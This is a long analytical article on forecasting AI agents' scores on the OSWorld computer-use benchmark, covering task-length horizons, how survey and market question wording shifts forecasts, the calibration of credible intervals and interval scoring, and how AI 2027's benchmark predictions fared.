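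A more specific problem for computer use is that an agent can fail on a single click. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. An agent that can't hit a small button will often keep clicking in the wrong place until it runs out of steps, and this can happen as easily in a ten-second task as in a ten-minute one. If developers fix the clicking, scores on short and long tasks may jump together, and a forecast based on steady growth in task length would miss that jump.

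*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use. Among the workflows that take people less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the AI models tested, and 44.4% were hard. In one hotel booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. A person can easily close it, but the agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot, and by then the button has moved.

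How to measure a task's length is also unclear. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering five operating systems, timed people and counted their actions. Its macOS tasks took the most actions (89.43 on average) but the least time (165.41 seconds), while its Android tasks took the fewest actions (45.63) but more time (207 seconds). Waiting for programs to open and checking files take time without adding many actions. A forecast based on actions, like the one on LessWrong, could therefore rank tasks differently from one based on minutes. Action counts also vary between sources. Epoch AI's median for OSWorld is six, far below the 27 used in the LessWrong calculation.

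Task length still helps predict whether an agent will succeed. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated phone apps, sorts tasks by the number of steps a person needs. GPT-5's success rate fell from 43.62% on the shortest tasks to 31.43% on the middle group and 14.07% on the longest, and every other model tested also did worse as tasks got longer. But GPT-5.5 did best on the shortest tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on the middle group and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest. Success must therefore fall at different rates for different models, so using one slope for all of them will give wrong estimates for some.

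### Longer tasks and OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld's tasks are too short to measure a long horizon. With the corrected lengths and a slope of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified corresponds to a horizon of about 20 minutes. But if a tenth of the tasks are impossible because of faults, the agent completed nearly 93% of the rest, and the horizon rises to about an hour. METR has a similar problem with software and calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

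METR's published updates up to May 2026 cover only software, but the results for OSWorld 2.0 allow a rough estimate for computer use. *OSWORLD 2.0* sorts its 108 workflows into five groups by human time, with the shortest group under 45 minutes and the longest between 163 and 360 minutes. These times are estimates from two annotators, who each gave a range such as "2–5 hours". If we assume typical lengths of 25, 65, 110, 150 and 220 minutes for the groups and keep the slope at 0.6, Claude Opus 4.8's full-completion rate of 20.6% corresponds to a horizon of about 15 minutes.

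That is close to the 20 minutes from the original benchmark. A 20-minute horizon predicts 24% full completion on OSWorld 2.0, and the actual figure was 20.6%. The one-hour horizon predicts 44%, so the agreement depends on ignoring the faulty tasks and may be partly luck. An increase from 1.7 minutes in May 2025 to between 15 and 20 minutes in June 2026 implies that the horizon doubled roughly every four months, the same pace as in the LessWrong forecast.

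Each length group has too few workflows to test the slope. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20.0%, 19.0%, 16.7%, 5.0% and 0.0% of the workflows in the five groups, from shortest to longest. A horizon of eight minutes predicts 27%, 14%, 9%, 7% and 5%. The two patterns look different, but with only 17 to 25 workflows per group, the predicted and actual numbers of completed workflows never differ by more than two. The zero in the longest group is unsurprising because the predicted number there is only about one.

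The results do count against a simpler theory, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate would then halve each time task length increased by one horizon, so the horizon would be a half-life. Under this theory, Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified implies a half-life of about 12.5 minutes and predicts that it would fully complete only 6% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life theory for METR's software data, has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. But the paper also shows that comparing tasks of different lengths can't establish this. If each task had its own constant failure rate, agents would tend to fail the difficult tasks early. The tasks still in progress would then be mostly easier ones, so the average failure rate would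 fall even though the rate within each task stayed constant. Running the same tasks repeatedly can help distinguish the two explanations.

For forecasts about OSWorld 2.0, the current horizon is the larger uncertainty. Claude Opus 5's two published runs, at 44.33% and 31.43% full completion, correspond to horizons of about 62 and 31 minutes. Reaching 75% would require a horizon of about five and a half hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach that length about 10 months after the runs if the higher score is right, and about 14 months after if the lower one is. With a doubling time of seven months, it would take between 17 and 24 months.

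## How the form of a question changes the answer

Some forecasts are calculated from past scores or task lengths, and anyone can inspect their data and assumptions. Many other published forecasts come from people answering a question, and the wording affects their answers. Questions about nearly the same event have produced dates decades apart. Readers can also mistake an answer for the probability of an event when it is the probability of something else.

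### Five ways to ask about OSWorld

| Form | OSWorld wording | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed date | What will the best OSWorld score be on 31 December 2025? | A probability for every possible score on that day |
| Fixed-year | How likely is the best score to reach 72.36% by 31 December 2025? | The probability that the crossing date is that day or earlier |
| Fixed-probability | By what date is there a 50% chance that the best score has reached 72.36%? | A date, for a probability that the question supplies |
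| Choice among ranges | Will the best score at the end of 2025 be 50–60%, 60–70%, 70–80% or in another listed range? | The probability that the score falls in each range |
| Best-matching scenario | Which will best match the best score at the end of 2025: slow progress (45%), moderate progress (60%) or rapid progress (75%)? | The probability that each scenario is the closest of the three |

A published score can settle any of these questions, but the scenario question is easy to misread. If the best score were 68%, "rapid progress" would be the best match even though no system had reached 75%. A score of 30% would count as "slow progress", although it is far below what that scenario describes.

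### Converting one answer into another

A forecaster who has answered fixed-year questions for several dates has already answered most fixed-probability questions. If the probability is p₁ for date t₁ and p₂ for a later date t₂, it reaches a value q between them at roughly

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (q − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

The invented forecaster from January 2025 gave a 22% chance that AI would reach the human score by the end of 2025. Suppose the same person gives 51% for the end of 2026 and 75% for the end of 2028. Linear interpolation then puts the 50% date in mid-December 2026, and the forecaster should name about the same date when asked the fixed-probability question.

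The 90% date is harder because it lies beyond the last answer. A forecaster who sees a 15% chance that AI never reaches 72.36% can be at most 85% sure that it will, so the right 90% date for that forecaster is "never". A question that fixes the probability and asks for a date therefore has to allow "never" as an answer.

A forecaster can convert between score thresholds and score ranges by adding or subtracting probabilities. The chance of a score from 70% up to 80% is the chance of at least 70% minus the chance of at least 80%. Converting ranges to a threshold is less exact if the threshold falls inside a range, as 72.36% does here.

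### Two forecasts for the end of 2025

Two websites published forecasts of the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025, using the question from AI Digest's survey. On Metaculus, where users submit probability distributions, the combined forecast in June 2025 had a median of 72.27% and quartiles of 62.89% and 82.27%. The human score is just above that median, so the forecast implies a chance of just under 50% that AI would reach it by the end of the year. Only 11 people had submitted forecasts, so one or two more could have changed the figures noticeably.

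Manifold offered a choice among ranges. A share in the correct range pays out in full and the others pay nothing, so traders read the price of a range as its probability. Manifold also ran a version in which traders could cash out their winnings, and closed it on 12 February 2025. The prices were:

| Best score at the end of 2025 | Price |
|---|---|
| 24.5–40% | 5% |
| 40–50% | 9% |
| 50–60% | 11% |
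| 60–70% | 18% |
| 70–80% | 21% |
| 80–90% | 24% |
| 90–100% | 13% |

The top three ranges add up to 58%. Rounding brings the total for all seven to 101%, so the implied chance of at least 70% is 58/101, or about 57%. The chance of reaching 72.36% could be from 37% to 57%, because the prices don't show how traders divided the probability within the 70–80% range. If they spread it evenly, the chance is 53%. The market apparently had only nine traders.

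Converting both forecasts to the same form, with probability spread evenly between the known points, makes them easier to compare:

| | Manifold, February 2025 | Metaculus, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 60% | 63% |
| Median | 74% | 72% |
| Upper quartile | 85% | 82% |
| Chance of at least 70% | 57% | 56% |
| Chance of at least 72.36% | 53% | 50% |

The Metaculus forecast also shows how much asking for the best-matching scenario can inflate a probability. Of the three scenarios above, "rapid progress" is the closest match for any score over 67.5%, the midpoint between 60% and 75%. The Metaculus forecast gives a 63% chance of a score over 67.5%, but only a 43% chance of a score of 75% or more. Reporting the first number as "a 63% chance of rapid progress" would overstate the forecast by 20 percentage points.

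### Later dates from fixed-year questions

The conversions assume that people give consistent answers to different forms of a question. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, tested this and found that they don't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher to one form for the whole survey. The fixed-probability group said how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The fixed-year group gave the probability that the milestone would be reached within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

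One milestone was the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which this had a 50% chance of happening was 17 years away according to the fixed-probability group's answers and 34 years away according to the fixed-year group's. The groups had 875 and 837 people and were chosen at random, so a difference in their underlying opinions is very unlikely to explain the gap. Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

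The 17 and 34 years come from curves fitted to the answers, but the gap is just as clear in the answers themselves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answer to each question. The fixed-probability medians were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The next table uses the formula above to convert them to the periods in the fixed-year questions.

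| Years from 2023 | Chance given by the fixed-year group | Chance implied by the fixed-probability group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 77% |

In terms of odds, the fixed-probability group was between 2.3 and 3.3 times as confident at each date.

The survey didn't ask about operating a computer. The closest milestones were tasks such as handling telephone banking or building a website that takes payments, but Grace and colleagues publish only dates that combine the two question forms for those. The closest milestone for which Adamczewski compares the forms is the job of retail salesperson, which is only a rough substitute. The median researcher in the fixed-year group gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probability group, about 85% of researchers said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

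Nobody has established why this happens. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, so it isn't limited to AI experts. One possible explanation is that people take a hint from each form of the question. Those given a list of 10, 20 and 50 years may infer that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait, while those asked for the 90% date may assume that the event will become 90% likely at some point.

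In the 2024 preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues say they do not know whether one form of the question is more accurate than the other, and they give the two equal weight. A third method in the same survey gave a date closer to the fixed-probability date. Researchers estimated how far their own area had moved towards human level since they started working in it, and extending that pace gave a median of 19 years. But this is weak evidence, because progress in one area is a poor guide to when machines could do every task.

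The method of converting answers into curves matters much less than the form of the question. To combine the two groups, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Such a curve can't always match all three answers. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Yet when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

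### Tasks and occupations

Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" produced an even larger gap. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly so.

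Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. The wording also differed in that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people estimated dates for four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away.

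The gap makes selective reporting possible. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the survey and found that seven gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six of those gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski therefore recommends combining the two dates into one headline forecast. But a combined date would hide how heavily the answer depends on the wording, so it is better to publish both dates with the exact questions.

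### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in 2023. When it asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The percentage answer was 750,000 times higher. The second version both changed the format and added examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

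Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the institute's later work, cites the result as proof that wording can bias a survey. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) also includes a reply from one of the institute's researchers, who thinks the problem is more about measuring very small probabilities than about wording in general. That seems right for most benchmark questions, since "50%" and "1 in 2" are unlikely to produce very different answers.

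In *FAQ*, a post on the survey's methods, Grace discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something closer to 0.01%. Someone asked in January 2025 for the chance of a 95% OSWorld score by the end of the year might have typed 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. Asking for odds as well would show whether the forecaster meant 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

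### What carries over to benchmark scores

The form of the question may matter less when forecasting a benchmark score a few months ahead than it did in the AI Impacts survey. The researchers surveyed had to imagine machines that could do every task, and the fixed-year group had to look up to 40 years ahead. A forecaster asked about OSWorld can look up the current record, extend the trend and rule out a drop in that record, so the question is less likely to suggest an answer.

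If the effect were as strong here as in AI Impacts' tests, a forecaster who named 31 December 2025 as the 50% date would give only a 23% to 30% chance when asked directly how likely a match is by that day. This gap is probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect, but AI Impacts did not test questions about a score within the next year.

The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts offer a little evidence that form matters less for scores. One site asked for a full distribution and the other for a choice among ranges, yet the implied chances of reaching 70% were within two percentage points. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the forecasts came from different people four months apart and the record score had risen in between. The comparison also doesn't cover the difference between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, where AI Impacts found the effect.

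### A market with no way to bet on "no"

A more basic fault is to leave out a possible outcome. Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?* asked when the best score would reach 95%. Traders could choose only among the four quarters of 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Price |
|---|---|
| January–March | 20% |
| April–June | 29% |
| July–September | 31% |
| October–December | 20% |

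These prices add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for the outcome that no system reaches 95% in 2026. One commenter asked what would happen in that case, which the published rules don't cover. Under those rules, the market is cancelled if the maintainers substantially change or discontinue the benchmark, but not if the year ends without a 95% score.

The most that these prices can mean is the chance of each quarter if AI reaches 95% at some point in 2026. To get an ordinary probability, a reader would have to multiply by the chance that this happens at all:

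P(January–March) = P(January–March, given a 2026 crossing) × P(a 2026 crossing)

The first quarter's 20% is its share of the total chance of reaching 95% in 2026, so if that total were 10%, the first quarter's chance would be 2%. The first two quarters together had 49% of the total, but the record on the verified list was still only 90.2% in July.

Even the conditional reading overstates what these prices show. The market seems to have had only two traders, and all four prices are close to the 25% that an even split would give, so they may reflect little more than the number of options. Adding a "not in 2026" option would have fixed the form of the question, but a market this small would still have been poor evidence.

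### When shares of a vote became probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts for forecasts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, but even the slow scenario included considerable computer use. In that scenario, AI could book a week's family holiday, and could do well-defined household tasks of up to an hour as well as a competent human assistant.

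The experts then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of progress. On average they predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's report and announcement originally presented these numbers as probabilities, such as "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

Bouchard made three objections. First, the announcement left out the words "best matching", so readers could think that experts gave a 23% chance to everything in the rapid scenario. Second, the slow scenario assumed so much progress that it may have pulled all the answers upwards. Third, a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

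A blogger called titotal worked through the difference between votes and probabilities. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the expected vote depends on the chance of rapid progress and on how well the panel will recognise it. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is

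s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With p = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, the expected share is 36%, well above the expert's real probability of 23%. The expert's best answer also depends on the scoring method. It is 36% if the institute penalises the squared error, as titotal says it does, but it would be 20%, the share in the more likely case, if the institute penalised the absolute error.

Running the formula backwards shows how little the published 23% reveals:

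| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |

Few experts probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, later admitted to misreading the question. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the experts thought they were answering, and that correcting the report can't fix the data.

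By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, the institute can count votes to score the forecasts. They also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

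Their defence is reasonable for something as vague as general AI progress, but it doesn't apply to OSWorld, where a published score can settle the question. Asking what share of experts will say that AI has reached 72.36% would only add confusion. Almost all of them would presumably agree once the score was out, so a forecaster who thought the probability was 40% might answer 0%, and one who thought it was 60% might answer 100%. For vague outcomes, titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions about how the panel will vote.

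### A well-formed question

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys made some mistakes that question writers should guard against. In the 2023 survey, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, probably because they took the periods for separate options. Others wrote a calendar year where the question asked for a number of years, or answered "never", which Grace and colleagues had to record as 100 million years.

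A question that avoids these problems, and repairs the 2026 market, could read:

> The record on OSWorld-Verified was 90.2% in July 2026. This question is about when an AI system will first score at least 95%, under the model resolution rule given earlier, with 95% in place of 72.36%. **Part A.** What is the probability that this will have happened by the end of each of these days: 30 June 2027, 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028? The probabilities are cumulative, so they cannot fall from one date to the next. The remainder after the last date is your probability that it happens later or never. For any probability below 1%, please also give the odds as "1 in X". **Part B.** On what calendar date does your probability reach 50%? You may answer "never".

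The organiser should show Part B first to a random half of the forecasters, and publish the first answers from each half separately. That would measure how the form of a benchmark question changes the answer. Forecasters should then compare their two answers. Someone who gives 10%, 20% and 40% in Part A can't name March 2028 in Part B, because their probability for the end of that year is still only 40%. They have to change one answer before submitting the forecast.

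## Confidence ranges and the accuracy of the 2025 forecasts

A "confident" forecast may be one that gives an event a high probability, one with a narrow credible interval, or one that the forecaster would need a lot of new evidence to change. A credible interval is a range that the forecaster believes contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 80%. The forecasts for OSWorld at the end of 2025 show why these three kinds of confidence need to be checked separately.

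### Three meanings of confidence

A forecaster who gives a wider range for the best OSWorld score can still be more certain about whether AI will reach the human score. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval of 71% to 74%, with a median of 72.36%, which is the human score. The interval is narrow, but the forecaster gives AI only a 50% chance of reaching the human score. A second forecaster gives an interval of 30% to 60%, which is ten times as wide, but is 97% sure that AI will not reach the human score.

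Two forecasters can give the same interval but differ in how readily they would revise it. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% over ten single-attempt runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A forecaster who has seen those runs could give an 80% interval of roughly 60% to 65% for the next one, and one more result would barely change it. A forecaster who has only heard a rumour about the agent might give the same interval and abandon it after seeing one result.

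Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and wrote a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that the ones for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

Forecasters seldom report how readily they would revise their forecasts. They could state in advance what result would change a forecast and by how much, for example "if a new model scores above 35% by February, my median goes from 60% to 70%". If a forecaster had set that condition in January 2025, it would have been met within weeks, when OpenAI released Operator with a score of 38.1%.

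### Who answered AI Digest's survey

The largest set of OSWorld forecasts comes from AI Digest's survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. After filtering, the survey had 421 respondents, mostly people who had seen it on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Every question was optional, and 352 people answered the OSWorld question.

The respondents were an unusual group. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Some were experienced forecasters, including Cotra, who finished third on the survey's leaderboard.

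The survey page gave respondents a good deal to work with. As Binksmith and colleagues reproduce it, it showed example tasks, the students' 72.4% and their median time of about two minutes. It also listed three AI results:

| System | Score | What the AI received |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR with GPT-4o | 24.5% | Screenshots with numbered marks on the buttons and fields |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22.0% | Screenshots only |
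| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 12.24% | A text description of the screen only |

The median forecast for the best score on 31 December 2025 was 60%, which would have closed 74% of the gap between the 24.5% record and the human score. The record rose to 72.6% and closed the whole gap, so a group that expected unusually fast AI progress was too cautious about this benchmark.

The median forecast was 6.3 points below the original official result of 66.3%. The correction described earlier raised that result to 72.6%, which doubles the error to 12.6 points. That is almost five months of progress at the 2.6 points a month implied by the four-score fit. Epoch AI calls the forecast "fairly close", which is reasonable for a 6.3-point error but generous for a 12.6-point one.

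### Why some forecasts were high and others low

Few respondents explained their answers. Only 33 did so on the revenue question, for example. Epoch AI concludes from the OSWorld explanations that people disagreed mainly about why the tasks were hard. Respondents with high forecasts tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that developers would solve with more time and effort, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks required combining vision with language, a known weakness of language models.

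Forecasters who predicted low scores had good evidence, since inaccurate clicks were common in the failures that Xie and colleagues examined. But their argument depended on agents having to click, and Epoch AI thinks few people knew then how many of the tasks an agent could do without the graphical interface. CoACT-1, which held the record in August 2025, combined clicking with running code directly. Forecasters who predicted high scores were also right about the effort, as the release of Operator soon showed.

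Forecasters also can't get a number from an argument about difficulty alone. If they believe vision is the bottleneck, they still have to estimate how many of the 369 tasks depend on it and how long that weakness will take to fix. They would have learned more from sorting a sample of 30 tasks by whether a script could do them than from arguing about multimodal models in general.

### The o3 announcement

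OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, partway through the survey, and Binksmith and colleagues found that forecasts made afterwards were generally more bullish. The clearest change was on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast went from about 30% below the eventual result of 40.7% to about 10% above it. These differences must be in percentage points, because o3's score had already passed the earlier median.

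The o3 announcement was only indirect evidence about OSWorld, because the survey page listed no AI results for o3. Anyone who raised their OSWorld forecast in response had to assume that a jump in mathematics and coding would carry over to operating a computer. Reasoning models eventually did well on OSWorld, but Operator set its first record with a model based on GPT-4o. A forecaster who was swayed by o3 could therefore have been closer to the outcome partly for the wrong reason.

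The survey's median combines forecasts made before o3 with forecasts made afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announces the next survey, counts 138 ranked respondents in the early group and 275 in the later one. It also shows that the later group had an advantage, so a leaderboard that ranks everyone together partly reflects when people forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project and forecast before o3, came 41st overall. Only 7 of the other 137 early forecasters (5%) ranked above him, compared with 33 of the 275 later ones (12%).

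### How many of the 80% intervals were right

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast, and about a third of them did. This table gives the results for all seven questions with a numerical answer. The figures are from Epoch AI, and the counts are calculated from its percentages.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
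|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 129 of 149 (86.6%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127 of 146 (87.0%) |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 91 of 130 (70.0%) |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 109 of 127 (85.8%) |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 101 of 132 (76.5%) |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 64 of 111 (57.7%) |
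| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 81 of 111 (73.0%) |

For OSWorld, 85.8% is slightly above the 80% that respondents were aiming for, but Epoch AI probably calculated it with the old outcome. Its note about the correction covers only the main results table, and the appendix with the interval figures still gives the OSWorld result as 66.3%.

The correction would change every interval that ended between 66.3% and 72.6% from right to wrong. Only intervals that began between those two scores would change from wrong to right, and these must be rarer in a group with a median of 60%. A net loss of eight correct intervals would lower the share to 101 of 127, or 79.5%. Since 70% is a natural place to end an interval around 60%, a net loss of at least eight is quite likely, so the true share for OSWorld may well be below 80%.

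Even if the 85.8% figure were reliable, it would not show that the forecasters were well calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen over many questions, and this was one question with one outcome. If all 127 people had given an interval of 50% to 75%, they would all have been right with a result of 72.6% but wrong with a result of 76%. Adding more forecasters would not solve this problem, because they would all be tested on the same event.

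They also started from the same information, so one wrong figure on the survey page could affect more than a hundred forecasts. The page put the Cybench record at 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45%, but Binksmith and colleagues hadn't heard about it. The starting figure for AI revenue was also out of date, because it used an estimate for OpenAI from August 2024. Those two questions have the lowest shares of correct intervals in the table, though the out-of-date figures don't explain the whole error on either one.

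The people who gave intervals may also differ from those who didn't. Intervals were optional, and only 127 of the 352 OSWorld forecasters (36%) gave a valid one. People who chose to add one had probably thought harder about uncertainty.

Across all seven questions, 702 of 906 intervals contained the outcome, which is 77.5%. That is close to 80% and is better evidence than OSWorld alone, though it still rests on only seven events. For one forecaster who answers n independent questions, the standard error of the share is

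√(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With seven questions, the standard error is 15 percentage points, so an average of 80% would be hard to tell apart from one of 65%. Reducing the error to five points would take 64 questions, or about nine AI Digest surveys of this size. This calculation assumes that the questions in each survey are independent, but benchmark scores in the same year are not.

### Finding overconfidence before the outcome

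A group's forecasts can sometimes show that it is overconfident before the outcome is known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of these, readers gave a 90% interval, such as for how many human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) published the distribution of answers to that question and pointed out that no outcome could fall within more than half of the intervals.

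The best result the group can achieve on a question is the largest number of intervals that contain the same outcome. For example, if five people answer 40% to 60% and five others answer 80% to 95%, no outcome falls inside more than five of the ten intervals. Well-calibrated people should get about 90% of their intervals right over many questions, so a maximum of 50% on question after question means that many of them gave ranges that were too narrow. Carlini found the same overconfidence throughout the questions, even though anyone could have guaranteed a correct interval on the contest question by answering 0% to 100%.

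This test can't show which people were overconfident; the five who answered 80% to 95% may all be right. It also can't show that a group wasn't overconfident, because people who all give the same narrow interval pass the test and may still all be wrong.

AI Digest's respondents did not have this problem on OSWorld. 85.8% of their intervals contained the outcome Epoch AI used, whichever it was, so at least that many overlapped. One likely reason is that their task was easier, since they forecast one year ahead instead of two to five and all saw the same record and human score. The comparison suggests that good results on a one-year benchmark question are a poor reason to trust the same person's 90% range for 2030. It doesn't show that forecasters had learned to give wider ranges, because the tasks differed and the two groups came from different places.

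### Scoring an interval

Counting correct intervals rewards vagueness. An OSWorld interval of 24.5% to 100% was certain to be right, because the record could not fall, but it contained no information. The interval score corrects this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u that is meant to contain the outcome x with probability 1 − α, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the nearest end, if x is outside)

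Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval (α = 0.2), the score is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the multiplier is 20.

The multiplier is chosen so that forecasters do best by giving their honest range. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the penalty for width, but it takes ten points off the penalty for missing if the outcome is above the new end. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of an outcome that high, so the best upper end has exactly 10% of the probability above it. The same argument applies to the lower end, which leaves 80% of the probability between the two.

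The next table scores some invented intervals against both versions of the official OSWorld result.

| 80% interval | Score if the outcome is 66.3% | Score if the outcome is 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 55–70% | 15 | 41 |
| 45–75% | 30 | 30 |
| 65–80% | 15 | 15 |
| 30–60% | 93 | 156 |
| 24.5–100% | 75.5 | 75.5 |

With the original result, the interval of 55% to 70% scores better than the interval of 45% to 75%, because both contain the outcome and the first is half as wide. With the corrected result, the narrower interval misses by 2.6 points and scores 15 + 26 = 41, which is worse than the wider interval's 30. The two would tie at 71.5%, only four tasks below Agent S3's score. If AI Digest had rejected that score because of its cost, the outcome would have been about 67% and the narrower interval would have scored better. The ranking of two forecasters on a single question can therefore depend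 on a decision about the rules that neither was trying to predict.

The scoring rule heavily penalizes a narrow interval that misses the outcome. With the corrected outcome, the 30% to 60% interval does twice as badly as one that covers every possible benchmark score. A forecaster who believed that vision would hold AI back could have protected themselves by raising the upper end to 75%, which would have added 15 points for the extra width.

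The same score works for crossing dates, with the width measured in months. The range from the four-score fit in an earlier section, October 2025 to November 2026, is about 13 months wide and contains the verified crossing on 11 December 2025, so it scores 13. A hypothetical range of January to June 2026 is six months wide and misses by three weeks, which adds about seven, so it also scores 13. A narrow range that just misses can therefore be as useful as a wide one that contains the date. The method fails for anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance, because the upper end of their 80% interval is "never" and the width is infinite.

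### AI 2027's path for OSWorld

Some published forecasts have no intervals. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI could become far more capable than people within a few years. It forecast that the best agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, up from Operator's 38%. It also forecast that a leading company would have a model that scores 80% at the end of the year and would release it to the public in early 2026. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on extending straight-line trends, including those in benchmark scores.

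By mid-July, the record was 45.2%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that this was 20 points below the forecast, and that the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 10 points below its forecast. The post suggested that these milestones might take twice as long as forecast. If the whole scenario slowed by the same factor, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027.

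One of the scenario's co-authors mostly agreed, but explained that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, which the scenario never made clear. The critic had therefore compared a July score with an August target. Another commenter expected OSWorld scores to level off around 70%, because the scripts made fixed assumptions about websites that kept changing. The record passed 90% a year later.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the forecasts much more favourably in early October, concluding that they were late by "weeks, not months". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% at the end of September, and Agent S3 had reached about 70% a few days later.

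Commenters made two good objections. First, a month is a large delay for a forecast made only five months ahead. From 3 April to the end of August is 150 days, and the record passed 65% after about 183, so progress took 22% longer than forecast. Second, AI 2027 referred to the original OSWorld, while the new scores were for OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version. One commenter estimated the best score on the original tasks at 55.6%. By that estimate, the score rose 17.6 points in six months instead of the forecast 27 points in five, which is 46% slower. The post's defence was that the repairs had raised some scores and lowered others, and that the human score was still around 70%. The second part is weak because nobody has published a human score for the repaired tasks.

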